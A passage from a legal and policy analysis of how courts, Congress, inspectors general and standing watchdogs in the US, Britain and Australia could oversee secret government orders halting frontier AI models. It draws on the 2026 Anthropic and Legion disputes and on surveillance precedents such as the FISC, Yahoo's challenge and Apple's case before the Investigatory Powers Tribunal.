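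Legion's legal arguments were weaker. It said the order went beyond what the export act allows, and it also relied on the exception for "informational materials", as Harvard Law Review notes. That exception is in the sanctions law, which Lutnick's letter did not cite, so it would have mattered mainly if the government had invoked that law instead. The export rules exempt published software, but that exemption probably did not apply because Fable's weights were never published.

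The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case "was never just about Legion". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's published criticism of the June controls comes from one side's lawyers.

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that a judge had nothing left to decide. Courts recognise two exceptions that might have helped Legion. A case can continue if the challenged action ends too soon to be fully litigated and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. It can also continue if the government voluntarily stopped the action and can't show that it won't resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off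 the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because that promise still allowed officials to put him back on the list for similar reasons in the future.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 was less reassuring than the promise to Fikre because he expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls, so Legion would have had a respectable argument that its case was not moot. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to keep paying lawyers to establish a principle. Anthropic had even less reason to sue while it was negotiating. When The Next Web asked about the lawsuit, Anthropic pointed to a statement saying it was "grateful to the administration".

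In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after filing, which is quick for a case of that size. At the same speed, Legion would have had a ruling on July 10, ten days after the controls ended. Officials can therefore avoid a judgment, deliberately or not, by keeping an order short. That is tolerable if short orders do little damage, but Legion complained that a few weeks without the best model could ruin it.

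### When the evidence is secret

Legion could sue because Anthropic had made the order public. A customer who only suspects a secret order has the same problem as the lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). They believed the government was probably collecting their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they couldn't show that this had happened or was about to. A bank whose model had stopped finding flaws in an encryption library could prove that the model had changed, but not that officials were responsible.

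Even plaintiffs who have proof may not be able to use it. In 2004 the government accidentally gave a classified document to lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity. The charity said the document showed that officials had listened to its calls. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that the charity could use neither the document nor its lawyers' memories of it. The charity later won damages using public evidence, but the same court overturned the award in 2012, ruling that the government was immune.

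The appeals court relied on the state-secrets privilege, which lets the head of a government department keep evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The judge dismisses the case if it can't fairly continue without that evidence. An AI developer could lose a case this way if its defence depended on how a classified attack worked.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the case that established the modern state secrets privilege, shows how the privilege can go wrong. The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without any judge reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the equipment, which a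 judge could have quickly discovered by reading it.

### How judges treated the Pentagon's claims about Anthropic

Judges also differ greatly in how much they trust officials on national security. In 2026 two federal courts reached opposite conclusions in much the same dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under the two exclusion laws. Challenges under the older law go to an ordinary trial court, while the 2018 law allows review only in the D.C. Circuit.

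On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely for Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

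Two Anthropic executives responded in sworn statements that a model on the military's systems does not change, that Anthropic can't access it or shut it down, and that the department tests every new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence. On March 17 Michael was still warning the court of a shutdown in mid-operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates.

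Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on national security, but she would not defer to a fear nobody could explain. She found that the designation rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if the department had shown it the memo first. Secrecy did not justify withholding the memo, because the department later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

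Lin also compared what officials said with what they did. Three days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models, which would have treated the company as essential. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. She could reach that conclusion only because she had the posts, memo and emails, and under a secret order a judge might have just the memo.

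On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these limits had stopped government users more than once. A disagreement over Claude's role in a military operation abroad had also left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

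The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought it absurd to call a stubborn supplier an adversary. The 2018 law covers "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as needing no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this reading turns an openly stated contract term into a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar argument in her dissent.

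The courts also focused on different technical facts. Lin asked what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, and learned that it could do nothing. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the limits that Anthropic builds in before delivery, which do exist. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But if unpredictability alone makes a model a risk, officials could exclude any developer's model on the same ground. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

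The D.C. Circuit found that the department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and then letting it respond. The 2018 law allows officials to delay notice when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. Lin had found no urgency. An emergency order to halt a model would nearly always come with a claim of urgency, so the appeals court's due process ruling may matter more to AI developers than its definition of "manipulate".

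The D.C. Circuit had also refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

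A halt would differ from the Pentagon case in one way that favours the company. The Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and courts give the government wide freedom as a customer. An official who switches off a model for hospitals and law firms is regulating other people's business. Lin made this distinction when she found that the ban on defence contractors having any dealings with Anthropic went beyond any purchasing decision.

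Neither ruling is secure. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the request will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

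### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The US Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to handle secret surveillance orders. The Chief Justice selects its eleven members from among federal judges. In an ordinary case, the government asks for permission to monitor one target, and only government lawyers appear. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start the surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, officials have to stop, and they generally can't use what they collected.

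That emergency rule would work quite well for an order to halt a model. Officials could act the same night, and a judge would see their evidence within a week even if nobody sued. The judge would still hear only the government's side unless the company took part.

The procedure for companies is closer to what a frontier developer would experience. Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress added in 2008, works in several steps:

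1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit general rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and handling their communications. The FISC reviews these rules, usually once a year, but not each target.
2. Officials serve a directive on a communications company, which must help immediately and keep the matter secret.
3. The company can ask the FISC to change or cancel the directive. A judge has five days to throw out a frivolous challenge and otherwise 30 days to decide, though the judge can extend the time.
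4. If the company refuses to help, the government can ask the court to compel it. Disobeying the court's order is contempt.
5. Either side can appeal to a special three-judge review court, and then to the Supreme Court.

Companies have rarely used the third step, but one company that did won its case. In 2022 the FISC agreed with the unnamed company that it was not the type of service provider the law covered, and the review court upheld the decision in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the case concerned a data centre. Congress broadened the law's definition of a service provider in 2024. The company defeated an overreaching order in secret, and the public then got at least a limited debate about whether the government should have the power.

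### What the approval rates show

From 1979 to 2012 the FISC refused only 11 of almost 34,000 surveillance applications, according to the government's reports to Congress. Critics took this as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that the total left out applications that officials had changed or withdrawn after the court's staff objected. Over three months that year, about 24% of applications changed substantially before the final decision. He also pointed out that ordinary judges refuse a smaller share of police wiretap requests.

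The Administrative Office of the US Courts counts the changes in its later reports. In 2018 the FISC received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 entirely. It refused about 2% entirely, but modified or refused at least part of about a quarter. These figures fit Walton's account better than the critics', although they don't show whether the changes were important.

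But a judge can question an application carefully and still approve it on false information. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The FISC had approved all four. Walton had told the Washington Post in 2013 that the court could not investigate for itself and had to rely on what the government told it.

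Approval rates would be even less informative for AI orders. Surveillance judges see hundreds of similar applications and learn what a weak one looks like. If a court reviewed three orders to frontier developers in a year, each about a different danger, and approved all three, people might not learn much from the total.

In 2015, Congress tried to make the process less one-sided by requiring the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders who could act as friends of the court. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. These outsiders can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain communications technology, but they have no client and no right to appeal. In AI cases, the technical role may be more useful, especially if the company is forbidden to see the evidence.

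### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo contested government orders before the 2008 law set its deadlines. In November 2007 it received directives under a temporary surveillance law and refused to obey, arguing that searching its customers' accounts without warrants violated the Constitution. The government took Yahoo to the FISC, where the whole case proceeded in secret. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, had a security clearance, but the government still gave the judges material he could not see.

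Walton ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. When the company appealed and asked for a delay, the government sought fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After ten weeks the total would have passed $1.7 billion. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013, or about the threatened fines until 2014.

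The review court let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, who could not have sued because they didn't know about the directives. An AI developer might ask for the same right. But Yahoo was willing to fight for its customers' privacy when obeying would have been easier, and few companies will do that for a bank that wants its encryption library checked. Yahoo also waited about five months for the first decision. A developer that had to keep a model switched off for that long could lose much of its business.

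### Apple and the British tribunal

Apple's challenge in Britain shows that a court can acknowledge that a case exists without revealing the secret. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice demanding access to encrypted data in its iCloud storage service. Apple could not lawfully confirm this. Two weeks later it withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users, who could see the change but received no full explanation.

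Apple complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases, and the first hearing was private. The Home Office wanted to hide even the fact that Apple had brought a case. On April 7 the tribunal refused, ruling that publishing "the bare details of the case" would not harm national security. It named the parties and the general subject but did not confirm the press reports.

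The tribunal can also hear public arguments about secret conduct, as it planned to do in Apple's case. The parties agree on "assumed facts", and the judges decide whether the conduct would be lawful if those facts were true. A court could use the same method to decide in public whether serving a foreign customer counts as an export, without confirming what any letter said.

In August 2025, before the tribunal had ruled on the notice itself, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. If so, officials replaced the order while the company was still challenging it. Replacing an order, like withdrawing one, can make a court start again.

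Prior approval in Britain is also a limited check, because the judicial commissioner reviews whether the minister's decision to issue a notice was lawful and reasonable, without deciding the whole matter afresh. A company that objects can ask the minister for a review, in which a technical advisory board considers whether the demand is feasible and what it would cost. The company can give evidence to the board, which would be valuable in an AI case because a judge might not see that an order that sounds narrow would force the company to shut a model down for everyone.

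### Security-cleared advocates

Britain created special advocates in 1997, mainly for people whom the government wanted to deport on security grounds. A special advocate is an independent lawyer with a security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues in closed hearings for the person excluded from them. A 2013 law extended the system to ordinary civil cases.

The main weakness is that special advocates generally can't discuss the case with the people they represent after reading the secret evidence. Suppose the secret evidence includes a report that a man met a terrorist in Leeds on a certain day. He may have been in hospital that day, but his advocate can't ask him. Special advocates have also complained that the government discloses evidence late and that they have little practical chance to call expert witnesses. In 2011, 57 of them told the government that the closed procedure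 was inherently unfair.

British judges have softened the rule in some cases. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the government must tell a man under a control order, which could confine a terrorism suspect to his home for much of the day, enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate effectively. This may mean telling him the substance of a claim but not its source. In June, officials could likewise have described the jailbreak that worried them while keeping secret how they knew about foreign interest in it.

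The ban on communication would be especially harmful in a technical case. An advocate reading a classified report on a jailbreak would need to ask engineers whether the attack depends on a setting that customers don't have. Frontier developers have an advantage over most excluded parties because some of their employees and lawyers already hold clearances. A judge could let a few of them see the evidence and discuss it with the advocate. Customers would still need somebody else to represent them, since a developer may accept a settlement that makes its product worse.

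### Judging a technical claim within days

Courts can rule quickly when they have to. On June 15, 1971, the government went to court to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on June 30. The judges in that case could read the documents and ask officials which passages were dangerous, whereas a judge in an AI case would have to assess an AI system.

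A judge who doesn't understand a technical claim will usually choose the ruling that seems easier to reverse if it is wrong. In the nearest precedent, that favored the government. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren had a few weeks to consider conflicting statements from physicists about whether it would help another country build one. He could not resolve the disagreement, so he stopped publication, because wrongly blocking an article seemed easier to repair than a nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

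To do better, a judge would first need officials to commit to one claim in writing. In June they gave different reasons to different audiences. The judge could give them a day or two to state under oath what the model can do, who could exploit it and what would make the order unnecessary. Pentagon officials had put their reasons in dated declarations, which let Lin see that those reasons had shifted.

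The judge would also need the model itself. The company would have to preserve the version in dispute, with its filters and instructions, and a record of the prompts that caused the alarm. Testers could then repeat the attack on that version and on weaker models already available to the public. Anthropic later published this comparison, and running it should take days at most. If the weaker models did just as well, the government would have to explain why it had singled out this one.

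Somebody independent has to run the tests. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, but few people have the necessary skill and clearance without being connected to a developer. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had been evaluating Anthropic's models until the order cut off its access too. An order could exempt testers from the start, and a court could keep a list of cleared experts so that it does not have to find one during a crisis.

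Such a court couldn't test some claims. Testers can't check a report that a Chinese agency plans to use a model, so a judge would have to assess the source much as the FISC does. Testers also can't prove that a model is safe. They can show that a particular attack works, but if they don't find one, they may just not have thought of it yet. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If the company must show that no dangerous jailbreak exists, it will lose every time. If officials must show that one exists, they need only a single working example.

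## Oversight by legislatures, inspectors and independent bodies

A court has to wait for somebody to sue, but a congressional committee can start asking questions as soon as its members hear about an order. Lawmakers usually learn of secret executive action only when a statute makes officials report it, an insider complains, or a journalist finds out. In June 2026 they learned from the news that the Commerce Department had written to Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) reports that four days after the letter, Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's military subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning. Senator Angus King, an independent, had not seen a full justification either.

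### The rules for covert action

The most developed American system for telling lawmakers about secret decisions covers covert actions, such as secretly arming a rebel group. These are operations to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. The rules are in the U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

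Before a covert action begins, the president must make a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the decision when the president makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding can't approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must list each agency with a significant role and specify whether outsiders, such as a private company, will help. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

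The president then normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may limit the report to the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. If he tells none of them beforehand, he must inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no specific deadline.

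If the president tells only the eight about a finding, he or she must give them written reasons for leaving out their colleagues. The other committee members must be told that the finding exists and given a general description of it, so for them it is what Pozen calls a shallow secret. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to every committee member or give the eight new written reasons for waiting.

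Congress created the Gang of Eight option in 1980, after President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, 2013).

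The eight members of Congress who are told about an operation cannot stop it, because the 1980 law expressly gave Congress no veto. They can object to the president or try to cut off later funding. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service complained that the members could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

In 2003, after officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, unable to consult staff, could not fully evaluate the programme or endorse it. He kept a sealed copy. The public learned of the letter more than two years later, after the New York Times had exposed the programme. A senator briefed on a jailbreak under the same conditions would probably also be unable to evaluate it fully.

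### Applying the rules to AI developers

An order to an American AI developer would almost certainly fall outside the covert-action rules. The June letter regulated a company at home, and officials acknowledged it. An order that secretly made a model worse for foreign users to slow a rival country's weapons programme would come closer to the definition of covert action.

A looser duty might cover requests from the NSA. The heads of intelligence agencies must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of activities other than covert action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), the agency decides which activities are significant enough to report, and then generally has 14 days to report them. For especially sensitive matters, officials sometimes brief only the four committee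 leaders, a custom that no statute requires.

The NSA could have decided that asking three companies to pause cryptography research was significant, or that it wasn't an intelligence activity. The public doesn't know whether the agency told the committees. The Commerce Department has no similar duty when it sends an export letter, so what Congress learns may depend on which agency contacts the company.

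The requirement to write a finding within 48 hours would suit an emergency order well. The June letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The requirement would not have delayed the shutdown, but by Sunday evening the president would have needed a signed document that described the danger and named the agencies and outside companies involved. Officials would then have found it harder to give one reason to Anthropic and others to reporters.

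Other parts of the rules are poorly suited to orders to AI developers. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversee export controls, so a report to the intelligence committees alone would not reach the members who know export control law best. The 180-day limit is also far too long, because the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and a developer may replace a model before 180 days have passed.

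The rule for certain military operations to kill or capture particular people may be a closer model. Officials can act before telling Congress, but the Secretary of Defense must send the defence committees written notice within 48 hours after the operation, as Brookings (2020) summarises it.

Notification also depends on officials' willingness to tell people they distrust. The administration did not notify the Gang of Eight as a group before it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and it gave Congress no advance notice before it captured Venezuela's leader in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) reports that the administration called the eight before another attack on Iran in February and reached seven. The covert-action statute does not cover open military strikes like these, but the Venezuelan case shows that the administration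 was prepared to leave out all eight when it thought telling them would endanger an operation.

Officials can also brief only members of their own party. In October 2025 they explained the legal justification for strikes on alleged drug boats to some Republican senators but left out the Democrats, including Senator Mark Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight (Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing*, 2025). A rule for AI orders would therefore have to require officials to give both parties' leaders the same document at the same time.

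### The letters and hearing of 2026

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the earliest detailed questions about the June order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contained twelve questions. The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the people who helped prepare them. They asked whether other developers' models, including unrestricted ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised the concern with Anthropic, whether they had requested a voluntary pause, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide.

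Finally, they asked whether the department had sent similar letters to any other AI developer. Anthropic had announced that it received one, but outsiders could not know whether another company had quietly complied.

The four members asked for answers by June 26 and offered a classified meeting if necessary. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about the models that day, but no public reply to the members is known.

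Most members of Congress can only ask the department for information it has obtained under the export rules. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls requires the department to provide any such information when the request comes from the senior member of either party on a committee that oversees those controls. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power on July 23 to demand documents about a loophole in the controls on AI chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

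Warren could make the same demand about the letter to Anthropic, and so could Gregory Meeks, her counterpart on House Foreign Affairs. The department might answer that the power covers information it "obtained", such as Amazon's report, but not a letter or analysis it wrote itself. If it refused, a member of the minority could not issue a subpoena. The courts also haven't settled whether a few members can sue. An appeals court let some House Democrats do so in 2020 under a similar law, but the Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2023 after the Democrats dropped their case.

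Meeks spoke about the June order on July 14, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, appeared before his committee for a hearing on the bureau's budget (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Meeks complained that the bureau increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Kessler told members that the controls on Anthropic had been a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026).

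A budget hearing gives members of Congress some bargaining power. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. But even the president's party had trouble getting a response. S&P Global reported that Bill Huizenga, another Republican, asked why the bureau had not acted on a letter four committee chairmen had sent nine months earlier about other technologies.

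Five Democratic senators wrote to six officials on August 3. They called for a public framework in law and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The text, published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), has nine requests:

1. The public process and standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict.
2. The legal powers that officials intend to use, including against foreigners inside the United States.
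3. The agencies and people who evaluate models and make decisions.
4. Any role for independent experts in testing.
5. How a company can respond to the evidence, correct a problem or appeal.
6. The criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, including how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.
7. The legal basis for changes that officials ask a company to make to a model, formally or informally, and how they record those requests.
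8. Steps to avoid cutting off American customers, allies, critical infrastructure and foreign employees who pose no threat.
9. Whether the restrictions might push customers toward Chinese models.

The seventh request may be the most useful, because it covers informal pressure. The senators mentioned cases in which officials raise the prospect of an export control if a company doesn't change its model. They also asked how officials keep records that comply with the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Records Act.

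The senators did not address the letter to the director of the NSA, although the June executive order lets the director decide which models the review framework covers. Some of the senators already had access to secret information about the agency. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the group, sits on the Intelligence and Armed Services committees (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), and Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Either they had not received the answers through secret channels, or they wanted the answers made public.

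No public reply to the senators is known either. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft of the unpublished review framework in late July and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The companies thus saw the rules before these senators did. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 6 that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

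Existing law gives Congress two more ways to learn about export orders, and both have gaps. The president must tell the two export-control committees in advance about any proposed amendment to the export rules and explain the reasons. Officials can avoid this notice by sending a private letter to one company, which changes what that company may do without amending the rules. The department's annual report on export controls, due by December 31, must cover its work under the emerging-technology section that Lutnick's letter cited, including which technologies it identified and how it controlled them, according to the text of the law on PolicyRisk. If the department treats the June order as part of that work, Congress should get an account of it about six months after the controls ended.

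The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called Congress "missing in action" four days after the June order. That was a little premature, since members of both parties later asked good questions. But they mostly relied on letters that officials could ignore, and no committee is known to have subpoenaed the evidence behind the order.

### What inspectors found in the FBI's files

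An inspector general is an auditor inside a government department who investigates its conduct and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors can read case files and question staff, whereas lawmakers mostly receive summaries from the officials they oversee. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) showed how much this access matters when it examined national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval, usually with a gag order.

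Congress ordered the review in 2006, when it renewed the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law that had made these letters much easier to issue. A year earlier, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales had told senators there was no verified case of civil-liberties abuse under the act. The Justice Department OIG (2007) lists 26 possible violations involving the letters from 2003 through 2005 that the FBI itself had identified. The FBI made about 143,000 requests for records in those years, so the problem looked very small.

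Inspectors interviewed more than 100 people and examined 77 case files in the Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco field offices (Justice Department OIG). The files contained 293 letters. According to a March 2007 press report, *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests*, the inspectors found 22 unreported possible violations in nearly a quarter of the files.

That is about one for every 13 letters, compared with one for every 5,500 requests in the FBI's own figures. A letter can contain several requests, and four offices may not represent the whole country, but neither explains a gap that large. FindLaw points out that most of the violations the inspectors found seem to have resulted from overwork and poor training, not a plan to evade the law.

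The inspectors also discovered that the FBI had been giving Congress the wrong totals. The files held about 17% more letters than the central database the FBI used to prepare its reports. Legislators could not have noticed this from the reports alone, because the only evidence of the missing letters was in the field offices.

A year later, the inspectors analysed more than 18,000 documents and visited three field offices to check a review the FBI had since done of its own letters (Justice Department OIG). They found that the FBI's reviewers had missed some violations.

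Of 34 violations in 2006 that the FBI thought serious enough to report to a presidential oversight board, 14 began when a company handed over more than the FBI had asked for, according to 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses* (2008). Agents often didn't notice and used the extra material. An AI developer could similarly do more than an order requires, for instance by making its model refuse all questions about encryption when officials had named only one library. A reviewer would catch this only by comparing the order with what the company did.

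The inspectors' work on "exigent letters" is even more relevant to AI, because the letters were informal requests. From 2003 to 2006, one FBI headquarters unit used them to get telephone records without legal process, as the FBI's general counsel told Congress (Caproni, *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, 2010). The unit sent 722 letters covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. It typically claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow, but often there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena.

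Employees of three telephone companies worked in the same office as the FBI unit. Agents sometimes asked for records by email, in person or on a sticky note, without even an exigent letter. They could also ask for a "sneak peek", in which a company employee checked whether the records contained anything interesting before the FBI made a formal request. Once a company is used to helping, officials may have little reason to seek a legal order.

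Agents did not record which investigation a request belonged to, so the FBI later had trouble justifying the records it had kept. According to the Justice Department OIG's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), the FBI concluded that it had to purge data on hundreds of telephone numbers because there had been no open national security investigation. The inspectors also set out to assess which senior officials and supervisors were responsible. Although the requests were poorly documented, the inspectors could reconstruct much of this from emails and interviews.

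The main weakness of this kind of review is that it is slow. Fine (2010), then the department's inspector general, explained in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* that the 2010 review grew out of findings in two earlier ones. It came out more than three years after the practice ended. At that pace, a full report on the June order would appear in about 2030. Inspectors can also do little for a company or customer while an order is in force, because they can recommend changes but can't cancel an order.

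The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine every is-informed letter sent to an AI developer, and Congress could require this, as it did with the FBI. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 of them in one night. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector general may therefore hesitate to investigate an order that the president personally approved.

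### Standing watchdogs in three countries

The United States, Britain and Australia also have permanent bodies that review secret powers from outside the departments that use them, but none was designed to review orders to AI developers.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and one party may hold at most three. Its members can see classified records, question officials, and ask the Attorney General to subpoena a private company. In 2014 the board published a detailed report on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The board concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis, and it could not identify a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

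In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member. It needs three to conduct official business. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that two of the dismissals were illegal, but an appeals court suspended his ruling. Even with all its members, the board would have a mandate limited to measures against terrorism, which would probably exclude a halt imposed because a model helps Chinese hackers.

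Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who serves a three-year term and whom the prime minister can't normally remove without Parliament's agreement. Judges in the commissioner's office approve surveillance warrants and the secret notices to companies, and its inspectors later visit the agencies to see how they used those powers. Officials must give the inspectors the documents and technical access they need. In 2019, inspectors visited MI5 within weeks of it admitting problems with how it stored intercepted data, and the commissioner called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful".

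This arrangement would be useful for AI orders because the same office would see both what officials asked for and what happened later. But the office may be slow to find fault with an order its own judges approved. The prime minister must publish the commissioner's annual report but can leave out passages that would harm national security.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor reviews laws but does not inspect individual orders. The monitor, usually a senior barrister or former judge, can read classified material and compel witnesses to answer. Ministers must present an unclassified version of each report to Parliament within 15 sitting days. In 2020, James Renwick, then the monitor, examined the 2018 law that lets officials order technology companies to help them. He recommended that an independent body with its own technical experts approve these orders. Ministers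 still decide whether to issue the most demanding ones.

| Overseer | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | What officials report, plus documents the committees demand | Elected, but the majority party controls subpoenas | Can vote to release secrets after hearing the president's objections |
| Inspector general | Department files and staff | Works inside the department; the president can dismiss | Public report without the classified parts |
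| US privacy board | Classified records, on counter-terrorism only | Two-party membership, but the president dismissed three members in 2025 | Public reports, subject to classification |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agency records, staff and systems | Senior judge on a fixed term | Annual report, which the prime minister can cut |
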